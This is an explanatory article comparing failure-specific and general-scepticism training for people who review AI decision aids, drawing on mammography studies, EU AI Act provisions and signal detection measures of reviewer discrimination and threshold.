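# Training reviewers of AI decisions: teaching specific failure modes or general scepticism

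## What reviewers do and the two ways of training them

Hospitals, welfare offices and banks use decision aids, which are automated tools that assess a case and give a member of staff a recommendation, score, diagnosis or alert. That person, the reviewer, makes the decision and can accept the output or override it. Decision aids make mistakes, and employers count on reviewers to notice them. There are two ways to train reviewers to do this. Failure-specific training teaches them the conditions under which their tool errs. Training in general scepticism teaches them that AI can err and that they should question it, without indicating where their tool goes wrong.

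### The four outcomes of a review

For example, a radiologist may read a mammogram while a decision aid displays a suggested category from BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System), a standard scale for grading such images. A higher category generally means more suspicion of cancer. The radiologist decides whether to accept or override the suggestion, which may be right or wrong.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
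|---|---|---|
| AI output correct | Correct decision | Under-reliance: a good output goes to waste |
| AI output wrong | Over-reliance: the error goes through | Error caught |

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that they override, and their wrong-override rate is the share of correct outputs that they override. A reviewer who overrides everything has a catch rate of 100% but also a wrong-override rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. Catching an error also doesn't guarantee a right decision, since a radiologist may reject one wrong category and pick another wrong one.

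Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, but it also wastes some of the benefit of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Radiologists who dismissed the software's output would lose some of these gains. In another trial covered by the review, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently made little use of the model's abilities, although part of the gap may come from how they phrased their questions to it.

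### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the tool raised no alert.

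The British Post Office scandal involved errors of commission on a large scale. A faulty accounting system reported losses that had not occurred, and the Post Office believed the system over its own branch managers. Kahn and colleagues put the number of wrongful prosecutions at 736. The system was not AI, but the mechanism is much the same. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie, summarises a study that shows errors of omission. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, so at least part of the loss came from looking less, which closely fits the definition of automation bias.

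Over-reliance is easy to confuse with automation bias, which is one of its possible causes. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output. A radiologist who studies an image with full attention and still cannot see that the suggestion is wrong has over-relied without any lapse in checking. The distinction matters for training because a reminder to check may help a reviewer who has stopped checking, but it does little for one who checks and doesn't know what to look for.

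### The mammography experiment of 2023

In May 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* how strongly wrong suggestions influence radiologists. They asked 27 inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with suggestions from a purported AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

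| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | Implied total out of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 24.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 25.7 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28.5 |

The percentages are group averages from the study. The last column applies them to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions among the 40 cases.

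Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms incorrectly. Dratsch and colleagues also scored how far the radiologists followed the suggested category when it was too high. The average bias score was 4.0 for the inexperienced group, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

A reader who accepted every suggestion would have scored 28 out of 40. The average inexperienced radiologist did worse, rejecting between five and six correct suggestions and correcting only two or three wrong ones. The very experienced group rejected about five correct suggestions and corrected between five and six wrong ones, a net gain of roughly half a mammogram over accepting everything. All three groups rejected correct suggestions at nearly the same rate, 18% to 20%, but the most experienced readers were better at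 telling which suggestions were wrong. More suspicion of every suggestion would not have produced that pattern.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The study compared mammograms with correct suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have rated the twelve critical images with no suggestion. Some of those images may have been hard to rate anyway. The researchers chose the 30% error rate, and the run of ten correct suggestions at the start probably encouraged trust. The percentages also count a slip between neighbouring categories the same as a missed cancer. Sánchez concludes more broadly that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the effects are. There is much less doubt that the effect exists and that it extends to specialists.

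### The same tool, two training texts

Suppose a hospital wants to prepare its radiologists for a decision aid of this sort. Suppose also that it has tested the software and found that it rates cancers too low in women with very dense breast tissue. (The software, the weakness and the figures are invented.) A text in the spirit of general scepticism might run:

> The software can make mistakes. Do not rely on it blindly. Examine every image carefully and use your own professional judgement before you accept a suggestion.

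A failure-specific text for the same software might run:

> In our tests, the software was wrong on 3 out of 10 images of very dense breasts, nearly always because it rated the density too low. For these images, decide on your own category before you open the suggestion. On all other images, it was wrong on 1 out of 20.

The general text is true of any decision aid, so it is easy to write and doesn't need revising when the software is updated. But it applies equally to every image, so a radiologist who follows it will presumably override more suggestions, both good and bad. In signal detection terms, it lowers the threshold, the amount of doubt a reviewer needs before overriding. The failure-specific text is meant to improve discrimination, the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, partly by describing where the software can be trusted.

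That text also has weaknesses. Somebody must first find the failure pattern, a describable group of cases on which the tool errs more often than usual, and the next software version may remove the pattern or shift it to other cases. The tool still makes errors outside the pattern, and a radiologist who has learned to worry about dense breasts might worry less about everything else. Some patterns are also much harder to see in an individual case than breast density is, such as those that arise when a tool predicts health spending as a proxy for health need.

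### Content, form and timing

The only important difference between the two texts is their content. Both are short, and the radiologist reads both before starting work. Real training programmes and experiments seldom differ in content alone. They vary in at least three ways: content (general or specific), form (telling reviewers about errors, showing them examples or having them practise on cases) and timing (before the work or at the moment of decision). These differences need to be separated before anyone can say what caused an effect.

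| Form and timing | General content | Specific content |
|---|---|---|
| Told beforehand | "The software makes mistakes" | "The software rates very dense breasts too low" |
| Shown beforehand | A slide show of errors by various AI tools | Ten dense-breast images that this software misjudged |
| Practised beforehand | Practice cases on which the software fails at random | Practice cases on which it fails mostly with dense breasts |
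| At the moment of decision | A permanent banner asking the user to check | A flag that appears on dense-breast images only |

A hospital might give one group of radiologists the one-line warning and another group an hour of practice on dense-breast images, with the right answers afterwards. If the second group catches more errors, the reason may be that they know about dense breasts, or an hour of watching the software fail might have helped as much whatever the failures had in common. We can't tell which, because the groups' training differed in both content and form. A fair test of content compares two cells in the same row, with equal time and effort.

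Reviewers also have to remember their training until a relevant case turns up, which may be weeks later and at the end of a long shift. A flag on the screen can remind them, but only where the software, or some other program, can recognise the risky cases by itself. An employer with that ability could just as well withhold the AI's suggestion on those cases or send them to a second reader. Flagging cases is therefore more a matter of work design than of training.

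Proposals for reducing automation bias often combine several of these approaches. In a news item from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, teaching them about the system's reasoning process and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Showing probabilities acts at the moment of decision. Teaching users about the reasoning process is training beforehand, and it could be general or specific depending on how closely it follows the actual system. Accountability is neither kind of training, since it may make people more careful without teaching them anything about errors.

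### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains duties that point towards each kind of training. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market, from deployers, the organisations that use it. Its strictest rules concern "high-risk" systems, including many medical devices and tools that help decide on jobs, credit or public benefits. In July 2026 the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act, softening one of these duties and postponing the others.

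Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied to AI systems in general since 2 February 2025 but has since been softened. It used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. Lawmakers judged this too heavy a burden, particularly for smaller firms. Under the new wording in the European Union's Official Journal, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must take account of what their staff already know, the context of use and the people on whom they will use the system. This requires some tailoring, but Article 4 does not mention the errors of a particular tool. The law firm CMS, in *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*, read the older, stricter version as requiring training that reflects the specific systems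 in use. It is debatable whether that reading also applies to the softer wording.

Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, goes further. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate and proportionate, "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system (point a) and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, called automation bias (point b), among other things. Point (b) is close to general scepticism, but it concerns a weakness of the reviewer and makes no claim about the software. A generic warning might satisfy point (b), but it is hard to see how it could satisfy point (a), which is about one particular system.

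Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", but it does not specify what the training should contain. A deployer who wants to make it specific can begin with the instructions for use, which providers must supply according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. These instructions cover, "when appropriate", the system's performance for specific persons or groups, according to the text in Springlex's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. A trainer would need this information to warn reviewers about an under-represented group, meaning one with too few examples in the training data for the tool to be reliable.

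The Omnibus changed the dates on which Articles 14 and 26 apply but not their wording. Both articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as decisions on public benefits. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as most diagnostic software, and for these products the Commission may limit parts of Article 14 where product law already gives equal protection. Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. If such a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

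## How to tell better judgement from more suspicion

The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to trained people, but it doesn't specify how to check that the training worked. Comparing how many of the tool's errors reviewers catch before and after a course isn't enough, because they will also catch more errors if they override more suggestions of every kind. Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates this change from a real improvement in judgement. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed using it for people who oversee AI. The "signal" is an error in the tool's output, and a reviewer reports it by overriding the output.

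### Discrimination and threshold

Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some impression of being wrong, faint or strong, and that the reviewer overrides whenever the impression is stronger than their threshold. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. The simplest version of the theory, set out in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), assumes that the impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for correct outputs and one for wrong ones. Discrimination, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At d′ = 0, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

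Nobody can observe these impressions directly, but we can estimate d′ from the catch rate H and the wrong-override rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(16%) is about −1 and z(2%) is about −2.05. The same two rates also give the threshold, c. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) uses the standard formula, c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]. A higher c means that the reviewer needs more doubt before overriding.

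The rates in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues imply a d′ of about 0 for inexperienced radiologists, 0.2 for moderately experienced ones and 0.8 for very experienced ones. These values are rough and probably too low, because they come from group averages and count a wrong suggestion as caught only if the radiologist then chose the right category.

An experiment with AI reviewers shows how accuracy alone can mislead. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five language models checked restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Half of the recommendations contained a planted error. The researchers varied how much detail the recommending assistant appeared to give about its own checking. When the evidence did not name the restaurant it described, accuracy fell from 80% with no account of the checking to 70% with a detailed one. The reviewers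 caught at least 99% of the errors throughout, but the detailed account raised the share of correct recommendations they rejected from 39% to 60%. Their d′ stayed roughly level, at 2.4 without the account and 2.7 with it, though d′ is hard to estimate precisely when reviewers catch nearly every error. Because all the reviewers were language models, the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show how human reviewers behave.

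The threshold can also move without a detectable change in accuracy. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. The signal in this study was the theme, not an AI error, so the threshold does not measure readiness to override the AI. Published values of d′ and c can be compared only between studies that used the same kind of signal.

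### An example with 1,000 cases

A calculation with illustrative figures shows how the two kinds of training could change a reviewer's decisions. A decision aid assesses 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. We assume that overriding a wrong output leads to the right decision and that overriding a correct output leads to a wrong one.

The untrained reviewer catches 30% of the errors and overrides 2% of the correct outputs. Since z(30%) is −0.52 and z(2%) is −2.05, d′ is 1.53. The reviewer misses 70 errors and overrides 18 of the 900 correct outputs, which makes 88 wrong decisions.

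General scepticism lowers the threshold on every case, and the wrong-override rate rises to 5%. If d′ stays at 1.53, then z(H) is 1.53 − 1.64 = −0.12, which is a catch rate of about 45%. The reviewer misses about 55 errors and overrides 45 correct outputs, for a total of about 100 wrong decisions, as many as if the reviewer had accepted everything.

Failure-specific training teaches the reviewer about a failure pattern that covers 120 cases and includes 60 of the 100 errors. The reviewer lowers the threshold only for those cases, and the wrong-override rate among them rises to 15%. With d′ still at 1.53, the reviewer catches about 69% of the errors in the pattern, missing about 19 and overriding 9 correct outputs. On the other 880 cases, the reviewer still misses 28 of the 40 errors and overrides about 17 of the 840 correct outputs. The total is about 72 wrong decisions.

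| Reviewer | AI errors missed | Correct outputs overridden | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 70 | 18 | 88 |
| General scepticism | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Failure-specific training | 47 | 26 | 72 |

(Rounding explains why the last row seems to be off by one.)

The third reviewer does better only because they are more doubtful where errors are common, not because they judge individual cases better than the other two. Half the outputs within the pattern are wrong, so extra overrides there often catch an error, whereas only one in 22 is wrong elsewhere and extra overrides mostly hit correct outputs. A sceptical reviewer who applied a single threshold to all cases would have to override about 67 correct outputs to catch as many errors, compared with the third reviewer's 26.

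This follows from a standard result, explained in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, on d′ and on how good or bad each possible outcome would be. If errors are more common in one group of cases than in another, the best threshold differs between them. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies the same logic to a person working with an alarm, who should be more willing to report a problem when the alarm has sounded than when it is silent. A reviewer who sees a known failure pattern is in much the same position as a person who hears the alarm.

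The third reviewer's d′ is about 1.98 when calculated from all 1,000 cases together, but still 1.53 both for cases that fit the pattern and for cases that don't. The reviewer does tell wrong outputs from correct ones better over the whole caseload, but only by using the pattern as an extra clue. Someone who saw only the combined figure might conclude that the training had also improved the reviewer's judgement within each group. An evaluation of failure-specific training therefore needs to report both rates separately for cases that fit the pattern and cases that don't.

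### When general scepticism is worth it

So far a missed AI error has counted the same as a wrong override, but in practice one is often much worse. A radiologist who wrongly overrides a reassuring suggestion may send a healthy woman for another scan, while one who accepts a wrong suggestion may miss a cancer. The next table adds up the harm from all the mistakes, counting each wrong override as 1. Its last row shows a reviewer whose training has gone out of date, as explained below.

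| Reviewer | A missed error costs 1 | A missed error costs 3 | A missed error costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 88 | 228 | 368 |
| General scepticism | 100 | 209 | 318 |
| Failure-specific training | 72 | 166 | 259 |
| Failure-specific training, out of date | 98 | 231 | 363 |

Reviewers trained in general scepticism catch 15.4 more errors than untrained reviewers, but also make 27 more wrong overrides. The training is therefore worthwhile if a missed error is more than about 1.75 times as bad as a wrong override (27 ÷ 15.4). Many employers in medicine would presumably accept that trade-off. The threshold rises to about 2.5 times if only 70% of the errors reviewers catch end in a right decision, because reviewers replace the rest with another wrong answer.

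The break-even point depends heavily on how well the reviewers performed to begin with. The AI reviewers in *Beyond Accuracy* already caught nearly every error, so they could catch few more by being more suspicious. Chen and colleagues calculate that a missed error would have to be about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm for the detailed account to be worth having.

Whether general scepticism helps also depends on the tool's error rate. With the same reviewers, and if both kinds of mistake count equally, it reduces the number of wrong decisions when the tool is wrong on more than about 16% of cases. Researchers often set a higher rate in experiments to collect enough errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and some experiments use 50%. At 30%, the untrained reviewer would make 224 wrong decisions in 1,000 cases and the sceptical one about 199. A warning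 that raises accuracy in such an experiment could lower it in a hospital whose software is wrong on 5% of images, even if the radiologists respond in the same way.

The example also slightly understates the benefit of general scepticism, because the untrained reviewer's threshold is already close to the best one when both kinds of mistake count equally. With the same d′, no threshold could bring the total below about 87 wrong decisions. A more trusting reviewer with that d′, who overrides only 0.2% of correct outputs, would catch 9% of the errors and make about 93 wrong decisions. A warning that raised this reviewer's wrong-override rate to 2% would reduce the total slightly, to 88, but one that raised the rate too far would undo that gain.

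The assumption that general scepticism leaves d′ unchanged is the most open to dispute. If a warning got a reviewer to start checking again, it would also improve discrimination. At a wrong-override rate of 5%, d′ would have to rise from 1.53 to about 1.82 for the sceptical reviewer to make as few wrong decisions as the untrained one, and to about 2.24 to match the reviewer with failure-specific training. Experiments are needed to find out whether warnings have this effect, because it cannot be derived from the theory.

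### When the pattern changes

Suppose a new version of the tool still gets 100 of the 1,000 cases wrong, but the old pattern now contains only 10 errors in its 120 cases. A reviewer who keeps following the training will catch about 7 of those 10 errors and override 16 or 17 correct outputs in the pattern. The reviewer will also miss 63 of the 90 errors outside it. The total rises to about 98 wrong decisions, which is worse than with no training and barely better than with general scepticism.

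The outdated training beats no training only if a missed error is at least about 3.7 times as bad as a wrong override. The example's best argument for general scepticism is that it beats the outdated training once that ratio reaches about 1.1, because it also catches some of the errors that have moved elsewhere.

The training can remain useful even if the pattern produces fewer than 60 errors. If missing an error and rejecting a correct output are equally bad, the lower threshold breaks even when about 30 of the 120 cases are wrong. An employer who retests the tool after each update could use a figure like this to decide when to withdraw the old advice.

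Suppose the trained reviewers in the example relax on all other cases, and their wrong-override rate outside the original pattern falls from 2% to 1%. Each reviewer then misses three or four more errors there but overrides about eight fewer correct outputs, so total wrong decisions drop from 72 to about 68. Some relaxation outside the pattern is reasonable if the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful, but it does more harm than good if a missed error is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a wrong override, as is likely in cancer screening.

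### Agreement, trust and the catch rate

Many studies of human–AI decisions report simpler measures than d′. For *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched for experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and found 22. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched to its answer. The three reviewers in the example show the problem with these measures.

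| Measure | Untrained | General scepticism | Failure-specific training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 95% | 91% | 92% |
| Catch rate | 30% | 45% | 53% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 91% | 90% | 93% |
| Acceptance of correct outputs ÷ acceptance of wrong ones | 1.40 | 1.74 | 2.08 |
| d′ over all cases | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.98 |

A fall in agreement with the AI shows only that reviewers override it more often. Agreement falls by nearly the same amount under both kinds of training, although the general course leads to 28 more wrong decisions than the specific one. The catch rate also rises in both groups, so a trainer who measured only that would count the general course as a success.

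Trust ratings are only a loose guide to how often someone follows the AI, and a worse guide to the quality of their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on a system had a correlation of 0.43 with how often they followed its recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, found that people with more trust gained more from correct advice but lost more from wrong advice. A course that lowers trust may therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit.

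### Measures of appropriate reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This is close to discrimination in signal detection theory, but they measure it differently. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's advice and answer again. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with helpful advice in which people switch to it. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with unhelpful advice in which they keep their own answer.

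Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, adapted these measures for language models in an experiment with 400 people. They also combined the two into a ratio, dividing how often people follow helpful advice by how often they follow unhelpful advice. A ratio of 1 means people follow both equally often.

Measuring relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance separately can show when people have only changed how readily they accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations that listed features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The comparison groups differ, but the results suggest that examples made people more willing to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

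The combined ratio is less reliable because it can rise without any improvement in discrimination. The fourth row of the table above applies the same idea to all 1,000 cases, and the ratio rises from 1.40 to 1.74 under general scepticism, although d′ stays the same and wrong decisions increase. Few people follow bad advice once they are suspicious enough, so the ratio becomes large even if they also reject much useful advice.

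A single overall score can mislead in the other direction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations in plain language raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations had not measurably helped participants catch errors, so a trainer with that goal would learn little from the overall score.

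Measures of this kind also leave out cases where the person's first answer matches the AI's, since these don't show which of the two the person would choose. Bo and colleagues excluded about 13% of the answers to their logic questions for this reason. In some of the excluded cases, the reviewer and the tool make the same mistake, which is especially hard to catch at work. Asking for an answer first also makes people think about the case before they see any advice. Bo and colleagues wanted this because their online participants had no stake in the task beyond their pay. But it removes much of the opportunity for automation bias, so the results may not carry over to reviewers who see the AI's suggestion from the start.

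*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It divides their shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the loss from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow it from cases where they shouldn't. General scepticism acts most directly on the first loss. If most of the shortfall comes from the second, as with the untrained reviewer in the example, a general warning can correct little of it.

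### Accuracy and predicting errors

The accuracy of the final decisions, often called team accuracy, is the outcome that patients and applicants care about, so every trial of training should measure it. But when the tool is usually right, accuracy changes little even if reviewers catch many more errors. In the example, failure-specific training cuts missed errors by a third but raises accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. Accuracy also depends on the mix of cases and on whether reviewers can solve a case themselves after rejecting the AI's answer.

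For this last reason, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues propose measuring whether people can predict the AI's errors, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025). Their participants read a question and said whether they would use a language model for it, without answering it themselves. After learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of 20 participants predicted its failures more accurately. An earlier study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues had found no gain in team accuracy from the same descriptions. This suggests that people can learn where a model fails and still not make better decisions with it. But the 2025 study had no untrained comparison group and used the same questions before and after the teaching, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

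Prediction tests have the threshold problem too. Someone who refuses to use the AI for any question will correctly predict all of its failures. A fair score also has to count the questions that the AI would have answered correctly, and preferably report them separately. Reviewers usually see the output as well, and may notice an error that nobody could have predicted from the case alone. Others may expect an error but accept the output anyway because they are short of time. A prediction test measures knowledge of the tool, which is what failure-specific training tries to teach, but not what reviewers do with that knowledge at work.

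### Which outputs count as wrong

All of these measures except agreement and trust ratings require someone to know which outputs were wrong. A hospital can often find out from biopsies or later scans, although it may take years. Unfairness is harder to establish. Langer and colleagues extend signal detection to unfair outputs, but point out that one must first choose a standard of fairness.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a tool that selects job applicants for interview. Its provider might state a minimum selection rate for minority groups, but it is unclear whether the employer's reviewers would have to adopt that standard of fairness. If the provider and the employer disagree, the same override can count as a caught error under one standard and a wrong override under the other. Switching standards would then change H, F and d′ even if the reviewer behaved in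 the same way. An employer testing training for such a tool has to settle on a standard before scoring any decisions.

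## Warnings and instructions to be sceptical

The example with 1,000 cases assumed that a general warning lowers a reviewer's threshold without improving discrimination. Researchers have tested the effects of such warnings, using messages of a few sentences that participants either read before starting or saw beside every output.

### Flight simulators and the verdict of 2010

Around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied automation bias in flight simulations. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a hiring experiment, summarises two of these studies. In one, participants showed less automation bias when the experimenters made them responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. In the other, the experimenters explained automation bias to some participants and encouraged them to verify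 the system. These participants performed better than both a control group and people who only received prompts to verify. Crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

Both groups knew they were supposed to check, so the advantage over the prompts suggests that explaining why people stop checking helped more than only asking them to check. The explanation teaches something like the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act calls for.

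Ten years later, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic. In their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), they wrote that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts as well as novices. They based this on an analysis of the role of attention in earlier experiments with automated and decision support systems, and did not run a new trial of instructions. Their explanation does make the pessimism plausible. If people stop checking because other tasks compete for their attention, reading a warning beforehand does not reduce that competition.

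Both findings may hold, though, because participants in the flight simulation could have made fewer errors after the explanation without avoiding them all. More recent experiments with simulated AI measured how much a message reduces over-reliance and how much good advice it causes people to reject.

### Catching more errors

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants played clinicians who sorted tissue samples into positive and negative by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. A pretend AI labelled the first 60 samples and got ten wrong. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who overrode a wrong label gave the right one. Participants then sorted another 25 samples without the AI. The AI's errors followed a perfectly regular pattern, as all ten were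 on samples with the same colour ahead by 60% to 40%, but none of the messages mentioned this.

The first experiment, with 175 students, compared ways of stating how reliable the AI was. One group read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The groups followed 13%, 20% and 29% of the wrong labels, respectively. But the first and third groups differed significantly only on the last five of the ten wrong labels, and the two groups given a figure never differed significantly from each other. Vicente and Matute nevertheless recommend quoting the error rate instead of the accuracy. They cite two earlier studies by Kim and Song, which found that either version made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations.

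The second experiment used a warning that could apply to any AI system. All 198 online participants read that AI can help to reduce human error. Half of them also read that "artificial intelligence systems are not infallible" and can be biased and make wrong recommendations. The AI made ten errors, which were false positives (healthy samples labelled as diseased) for some participants and false negatives for the rest. Participants who saw false positives followed 35% of the wrong labels without the warning and 15% with it. Those who saw false negatives followed 24% without it and 19% with it.

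Over the whole task, including the part without AI, warned participants made significantly fewer errors on these samples (p = 0.005). The drop in false negatives was smaller and not significant on its own, but the two drops didn't differ significantly, so there is no good reason to think that the warning works for only one kind of error.

The third experiment used the same warning with 243 new participants, some of whom worked without AI throughout. This time, warned participants followed 32% of the wrong labels and unwarned ones 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants who never saw a label got only 4% of the same samples wrong. Across all 60 samples, the error rates were about 6.3% with the AI and a warning, 6.5% with the AI alone and 3.2% without AI, so the AI roughly doubled the number of mistakes whether or not participants were warned.

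After the AI was gone, the warned group still got 15% of these samples wrong, compared with 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the unaided group. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the unaided one, and Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped people not to pick up the AI's bias. To show this, the warned group would have to differ significantly from the unwarned group, and it did not. One of these groups can differ significantly from the unaided group while the other does not, even if there is no real difference between the two.

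The second and third experiments could easily reflect the same underlying effect, even though the drop was about 12 percentage points in one and 3 in the other, because results from experiments of this size vary a lot by chance. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts that effect at about 9 points, with a margin of error of 7 points either way. Unwarned people would then follow about 32% of the wrong labels and warned people about 23%. People working alone get 4% of such samples wrong, so the warning would remove about a third of the extra errors caused by wrong labels.

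Peters and Scharlau found less than that. Their 131 participants sorted 216 images alone, then sorted images of the same kind in a second session with advice from a pretend AI. Some participants classified geometric shapes by colour, curvature and proportions, while others judged whether pictures of faces and objects were real photographs or AI-generated. Each task ran once in a laboratory and once online. The advice was about 90% accurate at first. Its accuracy fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks, then returned to 90%.

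All participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use it. One group also read that the errors could be very obvious to humans, and that intuition was a useful guide even when the errors were not obvious. They were also told to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. This group rejected 55.8% of the wrong advice, compared with 54.0% in the other group.

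The published d′ values measure how well participants sorted the images, not how well they spotted bad advice. Advice raised d′ by 0.85 in the cautioned group and by 0.89 in the other group. Wrong advice lowered it by 0.64 in the cautioned group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Correct advice raised it by about 1.4 and 1.5, and the statistical evidence supports a real difference between these gains. The instruction slightly reduced the benefit of good advice and did not measurably reduce the harm from bad advice.

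### The cost on correct advice

Bo and colleagues tested a disclaimer on chatbot advice. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone, then again with advice from the language model GPT-4o. The researchers had arranged for the advice to be bad about as often as it was good. In one of four groups, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", since the chatbot might not know the full context.

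The experiments on tissue samples and images bring the total to six comparisons between people with and without a general message. The figures to the left of each arrow are for people without the message.

| Task | Catch rate | Wrong-override rate | d′ for spotting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue samples, first experiment ("20% wrong" against no figure) | 71% → 87% | 1.0% → 1.6% | 2.9 → 3.3 |
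| Tissue samples, second experiment | 70% → 83% | 1.2% → 1.5% | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Tissue samples, third experiment | 65% → 68% | 0.8% → 1.2% | 2.8 → 2.7 |
| Shapes and real or fake pictures | 54% → 56% | 14.1% → 14.9% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Law-school logic questions | 44% → 56% | 34% → 29% | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Jar estimates | 39% → 47% | 20% → 26% | 0.6 → 0.6 |

(The d′ values are rough, because they come from group averages. The last two rows include only cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, accepting advice means moving more than halfway towards the AI's number.)

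The catch rate rose in every row. The wrong-override rate rose in all but one, though by less than a percentage point in four rows. In three rows d′ hardly changed, as the theory predicts if a warning only lowers the threshold. In the clearest case, the jar estimates, people rejected 8 percentage points more of the bad advice and 6 points more of the good advice.

In the other three rows, people also seem to have become better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. The gains for the tissue samples were 0.3 to 0.4, about what the sceptical reviewer in the 1,000-case example would have needed to match an untrained colleague. Assuming that general scepticism leaves discrimination unchanged is therefore too pessimistic for at least some tasks.

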